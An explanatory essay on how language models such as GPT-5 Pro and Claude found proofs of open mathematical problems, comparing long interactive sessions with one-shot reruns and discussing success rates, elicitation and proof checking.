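# Why a single prompt can reproduce a proof that a language model first found in a long session, and what this means for measuring capability

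## What does it mean to say that a language model can prove a theorem?

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, using patterns it learned from a vast amount of other text. Mathematicians now use such models to search for proofs, and the results depend a good deal on how they ask. In October 2025, two mathematicians in Los Angeles used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to settle an old question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a 1983 procedure for finding the lowest point of a function. The question was whether the method's successive guesses always close in on a single solution. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) describes a messy exchange in which the model proposed arguments and the mathematicians decided which to pursue. After announcing the result, they gave GPT-5 Pro one prepared prompt and no further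 help, and on the third try got what they judged to be a correct proof. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt covered only the continuous-time version of the problem, where a smooth curve replaces the separate steps, and ended with a suggestion about how to proceed. It still raises the question of whether the model could prove the theorem all along.

That depends on what "could" means, and before that on how these models produce text.

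### Why two runs of one prompt differ

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe its core as a function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the model's vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That token is added to the list, and the process repeats until the answer ends. A proof of a few pages takes thousands of draws, and each draw influences everything after it. If an early draw starts a sentence about bounding some integral, the rest of the run may be about that integral.

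A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic at that moment, changes the order of the additions. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A single run, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore one sample from a distribution of possible runs.

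A run also depends on its context, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines as the sequence of tokens that goes into the model when it computes its next output. In a chat this includes the model's earlier replies, so after a long conversation the context holds every abandoned argument along with the good ones, unless someone has cleared or condensed it. The context window is the maximum length of the context. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives GPT-5's context window as 400,000 tokens, of which 128,000 are for output.

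Recent models also write out long working before they answer. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) explains that developers train these "reasoning models" to keep their thinking tokens, usually called reasoning tokens, separate from the answer. The computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called test-time compute. A user can increase it by letting one run go on longer or by starting several runs in parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and test-time compute, rather than from larger models alone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times what benchmarks typically allow. Two evaluations of the same model can therefore differ greatly in how much thinking they allow.

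### Words for the ways of asking

A one-shot prompt here means a single request with no human reply afterwards. In an older usage, it means a prompt that contains one worked example for the model to imitate, and "few-shot prompting" still uses "shot" to mean an example. Jang and Ryu use the newer meaning when they write that GPT-5 Pro found the proof "in one shot".

In an interactive session, a person reads the model's output before deciding what to ask next, whereas in a scripted run all the prompts are written before the run begins. A one-shot prompt is the shortest scripted run, but a run can also have several prompts. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, used three to request a proof plan, a full proof, and a critical review, in that order. Their wording did not depend on the model's responses, so no one steered the model between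 turns.

Elicitation is everything someone does to get a model to show an ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage breaking a task into parts, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, and picking the best of several candidate answers. It also lists the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools or memory, or organises repeated attempts and checking. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what the same model would achieve with better elicitation.

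Two common measures are the success rate, which is the share of independent runs of one fixed procedure that give a correct result, and pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k such runs is correct. Neither applies straightforwardly to an interactive session, because the person learns something during it and can't repeat it without that knowledge.

### Three claims that share one verb

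"The model can prove this theorem" may mean that the model produced a proof once, that it produces one at a known rate under a fixed procedure, or that some procedure exists under which it would produce one.

The sum-product conjecture supplies an example of each. The conjecture held that for any finite set of numbers, either the pairwise sums or the pairwise products must be nearly as numerous as possible, and in 2026 four mathematicians showed that this is false for real numbers. Levent Alpöge then announced that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved the same result autonomously. As Huang points out, nobody has reported how often such a run succeeds or what it costs, so this is a claim about one proof. Huang's own three prompts, run eight times on GPT-5.5 Pro, gave seven correct proofs, which is a rate, though eight runs leave room for a true rate anywhere from about one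 half upwards. From that rate Huang draws a conclusion about the past: a disproof was "well within the capabilities" of a model the public could use before the human proof appeared. That is the claim that a procedure existed, and on this account it was true while nobody knew it. (Huang's prompt did state that the conjecture is false, which no one knew before the human proof. Trying both directions would have roughly doubled the computation.)

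An invented example shows how much the three can differ for one model and one theorem. Only what people did differs between the rows.

| What someone did | Correct proofs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with the model for a week | 1, at the end | The model has produced a proof |
| Ran the bare statement 100 times | 2 | About 2 percent under this procedure |
| Ran a prompt suggesting a line of attack 100 times | 70 | A procedure exists that works more often than not |

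If asked whether the model can prove the theorem, the first person will say yes, the second will say hardly ever, and the third will say usually, even though they agree on all the numbers. The claim in the last row would still be true if nobody had written the third prompt, but there would be no evidence for it. Even at the second person's 2 percent success rate, fifty fresh runs are more likely than not to include a correct proof.

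*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as a capability only if a model solves it with a probability above some threshold, to exclude lucky guesses. This is sensible for predicting what a model will do next week, but it is too strict for an open theorem, because a lucky proof settles the question as well as any other. Failures also need careful interpretation, as *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates with a made-up model and ten tasks. In one version, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and four on none. In the other, it solves nine, but each only on some attempts. The model has lost abilities in the first version and become unreliable in the second, and one attempt per task is not enough to tell which has happened.

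Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning treat ability as a claim about existence, so that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. This avoids treating every failure caused by a bad prompt as an inability. Guidance from METR (2024), a group that evaluates AI models, likewise separates "spurious" failures, which an evaluator can easily fix, from real limits. However, no number of failures can refute a claim about existence, although one procedure that reliably works is enough to prove it.

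This definition is also too generous if it allows any prompt, because the prompt could contain the proof, and then every model that can copy text could prove every known theorem. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question answers 23 + 34 correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. They propose varying the input and checking that the output changes if and only if the variation matters to the task. One could test the Nesterov prompt this way by changing the damping constant in the equation, which is 3. Jang and Ryu note that for constants between 0 and 1 the curve may never settle, so a model that is working out the proof should not give the same proof when the constant is 1/2. It should still give that proof if only the variables are renamed. Jang and Ryu don't report such a test.

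A rival approach averages over prompts instead of looking for the best one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires performance to stay above a baseline across a range of similar prompts, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, define true performance on a question as the average over its natural rephrasings. Wording matters enough to justify this, since in Jo and Wilson's tests of seven small open models, scores on the original benchmark wording differed from scores on rephrased versions by up to 15 percentage points. An average is the right figure for someone who wants to know what an ordinary user will get, but not for a mathematician who needs a single proof and can keep rewording the prompt, or for a safety evaluator who has to worry about the most skilful user.

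### How anyone knows the proof is right

All of this assumes that someone can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one, which is easier than judging most things a model writes. Harding and Sharadin count mathematical discovery among the abilities that are hard to measure with standard benchmarks, partly because a benchmark has to define success in advance. But a reader can check a finished proof of a stated theorem without an answer key. Two of Huang's seven proofs built their counterexamples by a route unlike any public proof, and Huang could still mark them.

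Huang checked all seven personally, with GPT-5.5 models helping to make sense of them. Expert reading like this is the traditional way to check a proof, but it sometimes fails. An early version of Jang and Ryu's paper included partial results for damping constants from 1 up to 3, based on an AI-written argument that looked like a plausible extension of the main proof. They had checked it less carefully than the main result, and later found an error that invalidated it entirely.

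The log that Jang and Ryu print from the successful single-prompt run also has problems. One step subtracts the integral of t(f(X(t)) − f\*), which never decreases, from another quantity and treats the result as bounded below. That requires the integral to stay finite, but elsewhere in the paper Jang and Ryu explain that existing techniques fail to show this, and conjecture that it may be false. A later step goes from t‖Ẋ‖ > ε to t‖Ẋ‖² ≥ ε², where only ε²/t follows. The theorem still holds, because the log's central idea of subtracting two energy functions so that most of the terms cancel is sound, and the proof in the body of the paper completes the argument without needing the integral. Whether the third try was a success therefore depends on the grading standard, since it found the key idea but is not a valid proof line by line.

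A proof checker tests a proof without relying on a reader to judge each step. In Lean, the best-known one, a person or a model rewrites the proof in a formal language where every step must follow from earlier ones by explicit rules. A program tests each step and rejects any that is unjustified, such as a bound given without proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Huang's seven proofs and Jang and Ryu's log were checked by human readers, so their success counts depend on how accurately those readers judged the proofs.

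One prompt might succeed where a long session struggled for several reasons, and more than one can apply in the same case. The prompt may contain a hint, meaning any information beyond the open question itself that makes the solution easier to find. The session may have been unlucky, or the prompt lucky. The prompt may lead the model to use more reasoning tokens on the problem, or the long conversation may have made the model reason worse. The later run may also have used a different model, or one that had already seen the solution in training or through a web search, which researchers call contamination.

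## What happens in a long session that ends in a proof?

The single prompt for Nesterov's method came after about twelve hours of work over three evenings in October 2025, which Ryu and Jang describe in their paper. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) also describes this work and quotes Ryu at length, but it differs from the paper on who finished the proof.

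### Twelve hours on Nesterov's method

Ryu chose the question. According to OpenAI, he wanted one that had been open long enough for others to have tried it but looked simple enough to have a short proof. He had tried this one himself years before and failed.

Ryu and Jang began with a continuous version of Nesterov's method. The method itself produces a sequence of points, each reached by a step downhill plus some momentum from the previous step. As the steps shrink, the sequence approaches a smooth curve X(t) that obeys Ẍ + (3/t)Ẋ + ∇f(X) = 0, much like a ball rolling over the graph of f with friction that weakens over time. Researchers in optimisation often prove something about the curve first and then adapt the proof to the sequence. Ryu and Jang credit a large part of the success to this approach, since GPT-5 and later versions fail when asked about the sequence directly.

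The model did not solve the continuous problem at the first request. It generated many arguments, about 80 percent of them wrong. The two mathematicians threw out the wrong ones and kept a consistent set of facts they trusted. When an argument contained a new idea, even a partly correct one, they extracted it and asked the model to develop it. They also decided when an approach was exhausted. Ryu tried nearly a dozen approaches before one worked, by OpenAI's count. He found that the model checked an argument better in a new chat than in the chat where it had written it, so he moved results into new chats and then checked the details himself.

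The idea that worked starts from an energy function that specialists already knew. Write f\* for the minimum value of f, and pick any point z where f reaches it. The energy for z is

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f\*) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖².

This quantity never increases and never falls below zero, so it converges to a limit. f(X(t)) therefore approaches the minimum value of f. But f may have many minimisers, like a valley with a flat floor, and the curve could in principle keep moving along the floor without converging to a single point.

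Suppose it does, and keeps coming back close to two different minimisers, z₁ and z₂. Both energies settle, so their difference H(t) settles as well. The terms t²(f(X) − f\*) and ½t²‖Ẋ‖² don't involve z, so they cancel when one energy is subtracted from the other. Let g(t) be the squared distance from X to z₁ minus the squared distance from X to z₂. What remains is

t g′(t) + 2g(t) = H(t).

The influence of the starting point on g decays like 1/t², and g approaches half the limit of H. But g is close to −d² whenever the curve is near z₁ and close to +d² whenever it is near z₂, where d is the distance between these two minimisers. Since g converges, it can't keep returning to both values unless d is zero. So z₁ and z₂ are the same minimiser, and the curve converges to it.

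Jang and Ryu call this proof "quite simple in hindsight", but Ryu and several other researchers had missed it. Earlier work had mostly tried to bound integrals like the one that undermines the single-prompt log, but existing techniques can bound them only when the damping constant is above 3.

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's account states who first wrote down the subtraction, and they describe the model's role differently. In the paper, ChatGPT's contribution was to generate candidate arguments, help rule out bad directions quickly, and "ultimately produce the final proof argument". In OpenAI's account, the turning point came when the model proposed a way to restructure the equations that was wrong as written. Ryu saw what was useful in it, worked it out more rigorously on his own, and tested it by asking the model targeted questions. OpenAI adds that the model suggested several key steps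 but could not assemble them into a complete proof.

If the paper is right, the long session had already got a whole proof from the model, and the single prompt only did so faster. If OpenAI is right, the prompt got something from the model that twelve hours of conversation had not. The paper is the more authoritative source because both participants in the session wrote it, but OpenAI gave its own model less credit than the paper did, even though the company had every reason to give it more.

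Jang and Ryu then gave ChatGPT the continuous proof as LaTeX code, stated the theorem for the algorithm, and told the model to prove it using the same ideas. They announced the continuous result on 21 October and the result for the algorithm on 24 October. That same day Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, who had seen only the first announcement, sent them a manuscript with their own proof for the algorithm. So once the idea was public, other specialists needed at most three days to adapt it to the algorithm. Jang and Ryu think they could have done this without AI in one or two days.

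Ryu told OpenAI that the problem might have taken him weeks without the model, but that he would have given up after three days of trying alone. Because the model kept supplying new ideas, he put off the decision to stop.

### Thirty-one explorations in an hour

A session from February 2026 needed much less steering. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, solved a problem that Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had worked on for several weeks. The problem came up while he was writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

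The problem concerns an m × m × m grid of points with coordinates i, j and k. Three arrows leave each point, one in each direction, and an arrow that would leave the grid comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to colour every arrow with one of three colours so that each colour forms a single closed tour through all m³ points. Knuth had done this for m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so solutions very likely existed for all larger m, but they had no general rule.

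Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words, which define the points and arrows and then state the task, for all m above 2: "Try to find a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles". The wording doesn't suggest a method. Stappers's coaching was about keeping records. Stappers told Claude to explore by writing and running small programs, to document each exploration before starting the next, and to keep the log in a file called plan.md: "After EVERY exploreXX.py run, IMMEDIATELY update this file".

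Claude first restated the problem as choosing, at each point, which tour leaves in which direction. It tried simple formulas for the choice, but none worked. A brute-force search for m = 3 was too slow. In explorations 3 and 4, Claude found a snaking path that visits every point, first in two dimensions and then in three, but the remaining arrows were hard to split into two more tours. In exploration 5, it studied those arrows more closely but made no progress.

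In exploration 15, Claude introduced the framework that lasted. It sorted the points into layers by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, so that every arrow leads from one layer to the next. Exploration 18 used these layers to find a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Exploration 20 used simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer and fewer bad changes over time, which could find solutions for particular sizes. After several more rounds, Claude wrote "Need pure math" in its entry for exploration 25, concluding that simulated annealing would never give a general construction.

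Exploration 27 came close. For every m from 3 to 9, it gave three tours that each visited every point, with conflicts at only 3(m − 1) of the m³ points. In exploration 29 Claude showed that no construction of that type could work. In exploration 30 it went back to a solution from exploration 20 and found that the choice in each layer depended on just one coordinate. In exploration 31, about an hour into the session, it turned this into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

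At this point Claude had a construction but no proof. Stappers tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m. Kim Morrison, of the Lean community, soon formalised Knuth's proof.

Claude did not solve the even case in this session. It had solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but found no way to generalise them. When Stappers asked it to carry on, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write or run its own test programs properly, so he stopped. In early March, another four hours with the same model brought partial progress, which sped up after Stappers suggested a constraint solver from Google's open-source tools. By 6 March, other people had settled the even case with the help of GPT models.

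The division of work was quite different from the Nesterov session.

| | Nesterov's method | Claude's Cycles (odd m) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ryu | Knuth |
| Choice of approach | Jang and Ryu, often from the model's suggestions | Claude |
| Decisive idea | Accounts differ | Claude |
| Detection of errors | Jang and Ryu, with some checking in new chats | Claude's test programs, then Stappers's tests |
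| Proof | Accounts differ | Knuth |
| Decision to stop | Ryu | Stappers |

### Four days on Kac's walk

The 80 percent error rate in the Nesterov session did little harm because the arguments were short and two experts were reading them. A session on Kac's walk in August 2026 had neither advantage.

Kac's walk is a random process on the rotations of n-dimensional space. Each step picks two coordinate axes at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. The question is how many steps the walk needs to get close to a uniformly random rotation. It needs at least n(n − 1)/2, because specifying a rotation takes that many numbers and each step contributes only one random angle. In April 2026 Pillai and Smith gave an upper bound of order n² log n. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (Liu, 2026) claims to remove the logarithm, which would make the two bounds match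 up to a constant factor.

Liu reports that the proof search took about three days and the repair took one. The main system was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in discovery, auditing and writing. Some steps were removed after counterexamples showed they were false. A collaborator later ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu reviewed the manuscript and made the final decisions, but nobody had checked the entire argument line by line.

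The preprint appeared on 29 August. Jiang (2026) records in *Resolvent characteristics and quadratic mixing of Kac's walk on SO(n)* that Liu withdrew it on 1 September, saying that the main result needed further rigorous verification. Liu did not identify a particular error in the notice. Jiang gives a separate proof of the n² bound that uses none of Liu's estimates. If that proof holds, Liu's conclusion was true, but that would not show that Liu's argument was valid. The session therefore produced a draft and should not be counted among those that ended in a proof.

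It also shows a weakness in having models audit a proof that a model wrote. Finding no more errors is a poor reason to stop looking unless we know roughly how many errors the audits miss. Still, the audits may well have removed real mistakes, and the counterexamples certainly did.

### The guidance behind the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. He found the proof with Claude, and most of what is public about the human guidance comes from his announcement.

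Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge chose the problem, a goal since student days, and set the direction. The plan was to combine two ideas that had already worked in a simplified setting. "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting," Alpöge writes, and Claude continued the work from there.

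Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov that settles an easier analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The proof instead uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some multiplicity. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. In this account, the human supplied the analogy, and Claude chose a chain length that made it work and did a great deal of technical work.

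It is hard to say how much the guidance mattered. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge may be the best at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computation. Giving a second mathematician the same model and budget would help separate the two, but there is no public record of anyone trying this.

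This proof was checked far more rigorously than the one for Kac's walk. Alpöge released it in Lean, as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all the files and ran the proof through two independently written checkers without errors. But Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen ingredients without proof.

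### Sorting the steps

We can sort the steps in these sessions into dead ends, restarts, human selection, new ideas and checking. These categories overlap a little, but they distinguish steps that a single figure such as "twelve hours" combines.

Most of a long session is spent on dead ends. Claude's final construction drew directly on only a handful of its 31 explorations. But people can often recognise a dead end only afterwards. The random search in exploration 20 seemed to be a dead end by exploration 25, when Claude gave up on the method, yet in exploration 30 Claude found the pattern in one of the search's solutions. Exploration 29 was useful because it failed so thoroughly that Claude could abandon a whole family of constructions.

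Restarting a session can help or hurt, depending on what it removes from the context. Claude stopped several times on random errors, and when Stappers restarted it, he lost some earlier search results, though the log still had at least a summary of what Claude had tried. Ryu started new chats on purpose, so that the model would check an argument without the conversation that had produced it.

The Nesterov session differs most clearly from Claude's Cycles in how much a person chose among the model's ideas. When a model offers five lines of attack and an expert asks it to develop the third, the request also tells it something about the other four. A choice among five equally likely options carries only about 2.3 bits, less than a single typed letter usually takes up in a file, but it may save hours. Stappers made almost no such choices during the odd case and spent his effort reminding Claude,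 after every two or three programs, to update its log. His later suggestion of a constraint solver introduced a new idea rather than selecting one of the model's.

New ideas are the rarest steps in a long session, and they are often flawed when they first appear. According to OpenAI, the proposal that led to the Nesterov proof was wrong as written. A grader who marked each reply right or wrong would have counted it among the 80 percent that were wrong.

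The way attempts are checked determines how much time and effort the other steps take. Claude could test a proposed colouring by running a program, so it could fail many times in an hour without an expert watching. Someone has to read an argument about a differential equation to check it, unless it is formalised. This probably explains much of the difference in pace between the two sessions, although the problems and the models were different too.

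All of these searches look shorter in hindsight than they were. Claude's rule for odd m depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or something in between. When m = 3, those options cover every possible value, so every solution for m = 3 gives a rule of this form that can be tried on larger grids. Knuth counted 4,554 solutions for m = 3 and found that 760 of them, or about one in six, give a rule that works for every odd m. Someone who knew this could pick solutions for m = 3 at random and expect to succeed after about six tries. Claude took 31 explorations because it did not know to try rules of this form.

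Published accounts also leave out parts of the work. OpenAI's story of the Nesterov proof does not mention Jang. Claude compiled the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, and Alpöge expects to correct parts of it. Knuth's exploration-by-exploration history reads smoothly because it follows Claude's summaries, and he mentions the restarts, lost results and repeated reminders only near the end, after hearing about them from Stappers. Ryu posted chat logs on X during the work, but the log printed in the paper is from the later single-prompt run. Finding out how much the reminders contributed to Claude's hour of work, or which of Ryu's choices the model could have made alone, would require the full transcripts, including those of runs that the participants lost or threw away.

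## How often does a fresh run find the proof again?

Measuring how often a fresh run finds the proof requires starting several runs from an empty context and counting the successes. For a session like the one on Nesterov's method, the ideal test would give the same version of the model the same theorem, once with a person steering and then in a fixed number of one-shot runs. Nobody seems to have published a complete test of this kind. The best counts come from problems that never had an interactive session, so they measure how repeatable a success is but not what the person in a session adds.

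### Reruns of the two session problems

Jang and Ryu offer the closest comparison between a long session and a single prompt, since they used GPT-5 Pro for both in October 2025, on the continuous version of the theorem. The prompt came from James R. Lee. It succeeded on the third try, and they report no further runs with that model.

The comparison is incomplete. The model called "GPT-5 Pro" may have changed during the month. Jang and Ryu don't print the request that opened their session, and they report no fresh runs of the question without Lee's closing suggestion. We also can't estimate the underlying success rate well from a count that stops at the first success.

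The rerun's argument also differed from the session's. Both proofs subtract the energies for two minimisers. The session's proof then solves the resulting equation and shows that g converges. The proof in the single-prompt log instead uses moments when the curve is close to one minimiser and moving so slowly that the velocity term drops out. It depends on the log's unjustified steps to show that such moments exist.

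OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5 Pro. When Jang and Ryu gave the problem to its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, the model searched the web and found an earlier version of their paper. When they told it not to search, it solved the problem, but they could not rule out that the published proof was in its training data. They give no success count for this model. Because GPT-5.2 Pro is a different model and may have seen the proof in training, these results can't replace the missing runs of GPT-5 Pro.

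Nobody appears to have published a one-shot rerun of the odd case in Claude's Cycles, with Claude Opus 4.6 or any other model. People found new constructions for odd m within days of Knuth's first note, but they worked interactively, with other models, and after Claude's solution was public. Maximilian Reitbauer, for example, pasted text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting rule is simpler than Claude's because it ignores the coordinate i, and it was already number 369 on Knuth's list of 760 rules that work. With so many correct answers, a fresh run could easily solve the problem without finding Claude's rule.

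For the even case, one prepared prompt did produce a proof. Ho Boon Suan had a program, written by GPT-5.3-Codex, that gave correct tours for every even m he tested. He pointed GPT-5.4 Pro to Knuth's note and asked it to prove that the program works for every even m from 8 upwards. It returned a 14-page proof that Ho did not have to edit. But the prompt supplied the construction, which Claude had failed to find, so this was a new task rather than a rerun of the old one.

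### Seven proofs in eight runs

In Huang's study of the sum-product conjecture, the first proof came from people rather than from a model in a long session. The study does, however, measure how often fresh runs prove a hard theorem.

The conjecture is easiest to see with small sets. If you add the numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs, you get only 19 different sums, but if you multiply them in pairs you get 42 different products. The powers of two from 1 to 512 behave the other way round, with 19 products and 55 sums. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that no large set can keep both counts low:

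max(|A + A|, |A · A|) ≥ |A|^(2 − o(1)).

Here A + A is the set of pairwise sums, A · A is the set of pairwise products, the bars denote the number of elements, and o(1) shrinks to zero as A grows. The theorem Huang wanted proved states the opposite for real numbers, namely that for some fixed c > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets where both counts are at most |A|^(2 − c).

In the system prompt, Huang told GPT-5.5 Pro that the theorem had recently been proved and that its task was to construct a proof independently. In the first prompt, Huang stated the theorem and asked for the most promising approach, with a precise account of each remaining gap and whether it looked closable. The second prompt was a single sentence in which Huang asked for a complete proof and allowed the model to change its approach. In the third, Huang asked it to look for errors in what it had written, fix them and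 write everything out in full. All three prompts were in one conversation, so the model's own plan and draft were in its context when it received the third.

The 7 in 8 result comes from using the whole three-prompt script. Huang reports no runs with the three requests merged into one, so we don't know how much the separate planning and review stages helped. That comparison would be easy to run because nothing in the second and third prompts is specific to this theorem.

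The model version makes contamination very unlikely. Huang used a snapshot of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April 2026, with tools and web search off. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced its disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about unit distances, and that result inspired the four mathematicians who first disproved the sum-product conjecture. The model could not have seen either proof. It started with the information that the sum-product conjecture was false, which the mathematicians didn't have, but without the unit distance proof that gave them a lead. A published transcript in which the same model received that proof as a guide is therefore a different kind of test.

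The eight runs used an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens, ranging from 99,000 to 182,200. In two of them, the first plan went in the wrong direction. One recovered during the second stage, after nearly 72,000 more tokens of thinking, and ended in a correct proof. The other was the longest run and the only one that failed. It used 56,400 tokens in the review stage, compared with an average of 17,400 for the successful runs, because the model was still working on the unfinished proof instead of checking it.

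Huang compares this to chess, where a long think often means that the player hasn't found the plan yet. That seems right for these runs, but long runs are still useful. Stopping every run at 120,000 tokens would have lost three of the seven proofs.

The failed run was also unusually easy to grade because the model said its argument was incomplete and identified the gap. In the Nesterov log, however, the model presents its unjustified steps as a finished proof.

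### The same theorem by different arguments

The seven proofs differ enough that it matters what counts as finding "the proof" again. Huang compared them with three others: the human proof, one that GPT-5.5 Pro produced when given the unit distance proof, and one from Claude Mythos.

All ten proofs start with the same idea of building the set inside number fields, which extend the rational numbers with the roots of some polynomial. In the fields these proofs use, every element corresponds to a list of d real numbers, where d is the field's degree, and addition and multiplication work entry by entry. The proofs take a sequence of such fields with d growing without limit, chosen so that their algebraic integers (the counterparts of whole numbers) don't become too sparse. Finally, they keep only one entry from each list, which turns the set into real numbers without changing how many sums and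 products it has.

High dimension helps because the size of A grows exponentially with d. Saving a constant factor in each dimension therefore reduces the number of products from |A|² to |A|^(2 − c), which is enough for the theorem.

Five of Huang's seven proofs, and all three of the others, get the saving from units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. They build A by multiplying every element of a set of units U by every element of a second set P. A product of two elements of A is then a product of two units times a product of two elements of P, so

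|A · A| ≤ |U · U| · |P|².

One can choose U so that |U · U| is at most C^d |U| for some constant C. If nearly all the products of a unit and an element of P are distinct, then |A| is about |U| · |P|, and the bound becomes roughly C^d |A|² / |U|. This is much smaller than |A|² when |U| is much larger than C^d.

This condition can fail because two different pairs might give the same element of A. These proofs differ mostly in how they deal with such collisions. One of Huang's five proofs uses essentially the same method as the human proof. Another adds a fixed whole number q to every element of P, which removes the collisions for all but finitely many choices of q. A third avoids the problem by bounding the products in a way that doesn't require |A| to be so large.

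The remaining two proofs don't use units. They take every algebraic integer whose list of coordinates y₁, …, y_d satisfies

|y₁|^p + … + |y_d|^p ≤ T^p d

for some small p between 0 and 1. Adding two such points gives a point in a larger region of the same kind, with 2^(1/p) T in place of T. Multiplying them entry by entry gives a point in a similar region with p/2 in place of p and T² in place of T. What is left is to count the algebraic integers in each region. This needs less number theory than the other route, although the counting is harder.

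How often a run found the proof again depends on how closely the proofs have to match. All seven successful runs found the theorem and the idea of using fields of growing degree. Five found the construction with units, and only one handled collisions the way the mathematicians had. The first count is relevant to whether GPT-5.5 Pro could settle the conjecture, and the last to whether it retraces human reasoning.

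### Reruns of the unit distance problem

The unit distance result began with a one-shot run. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives more than n^(1 + o(1)). OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that δ can be 0.014.

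Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. The search may still have been long. About two months later, OpenAI explained that it had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In its working, the model raised the possibility that extremal arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and then wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look." A single run can include a lot of the kind of exploration that Ryu steered by hand.

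OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and with enough problems and enough attempts, one success might be luck. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of Alon's co-authors, wrote that he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until one worked, though he didn't claim that this had happened. The natural way to test whether the success was luck is to start fresh runs on the same problem.

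After mathematicians verified the first proof, OpenAI measured its models' success rates on the problem in fresh runs with varying amounts of test-time compute. The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of runs, the prompts or the grading method, all of which would affect how far the rates can be trusted.

Varying the compute was sensible, though. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, points out that a model that can keep going may abandon one approach and try another within the same attempt, so its chance of success on one attempt rises with the compute budget. A success rate is therefore not very informative unless the budget is given with it. These reruns also don't provide a matched comparison between a single prompt and a long session, since the original proof came from a one-shot run too.

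A different model later reached much the same construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a scaffold that coordinates many agents, in this case all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The system worked through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round into the next, much as Claude's log did for Knuth's problem. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's proof. This is a second example of a model reaching the construction, but it was a single run that ended in a draft, and it used a different model and much more scaffolding, so it can't be used to estimate how often a fresh run finds the proof.

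### Repeated attempts on other Erdős problems

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that in AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote this in *FrontierMath Erdős* and try to avoid the problem. They chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, including the whole-number version of the sum-product conjecture. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, within $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models they tested settled none.

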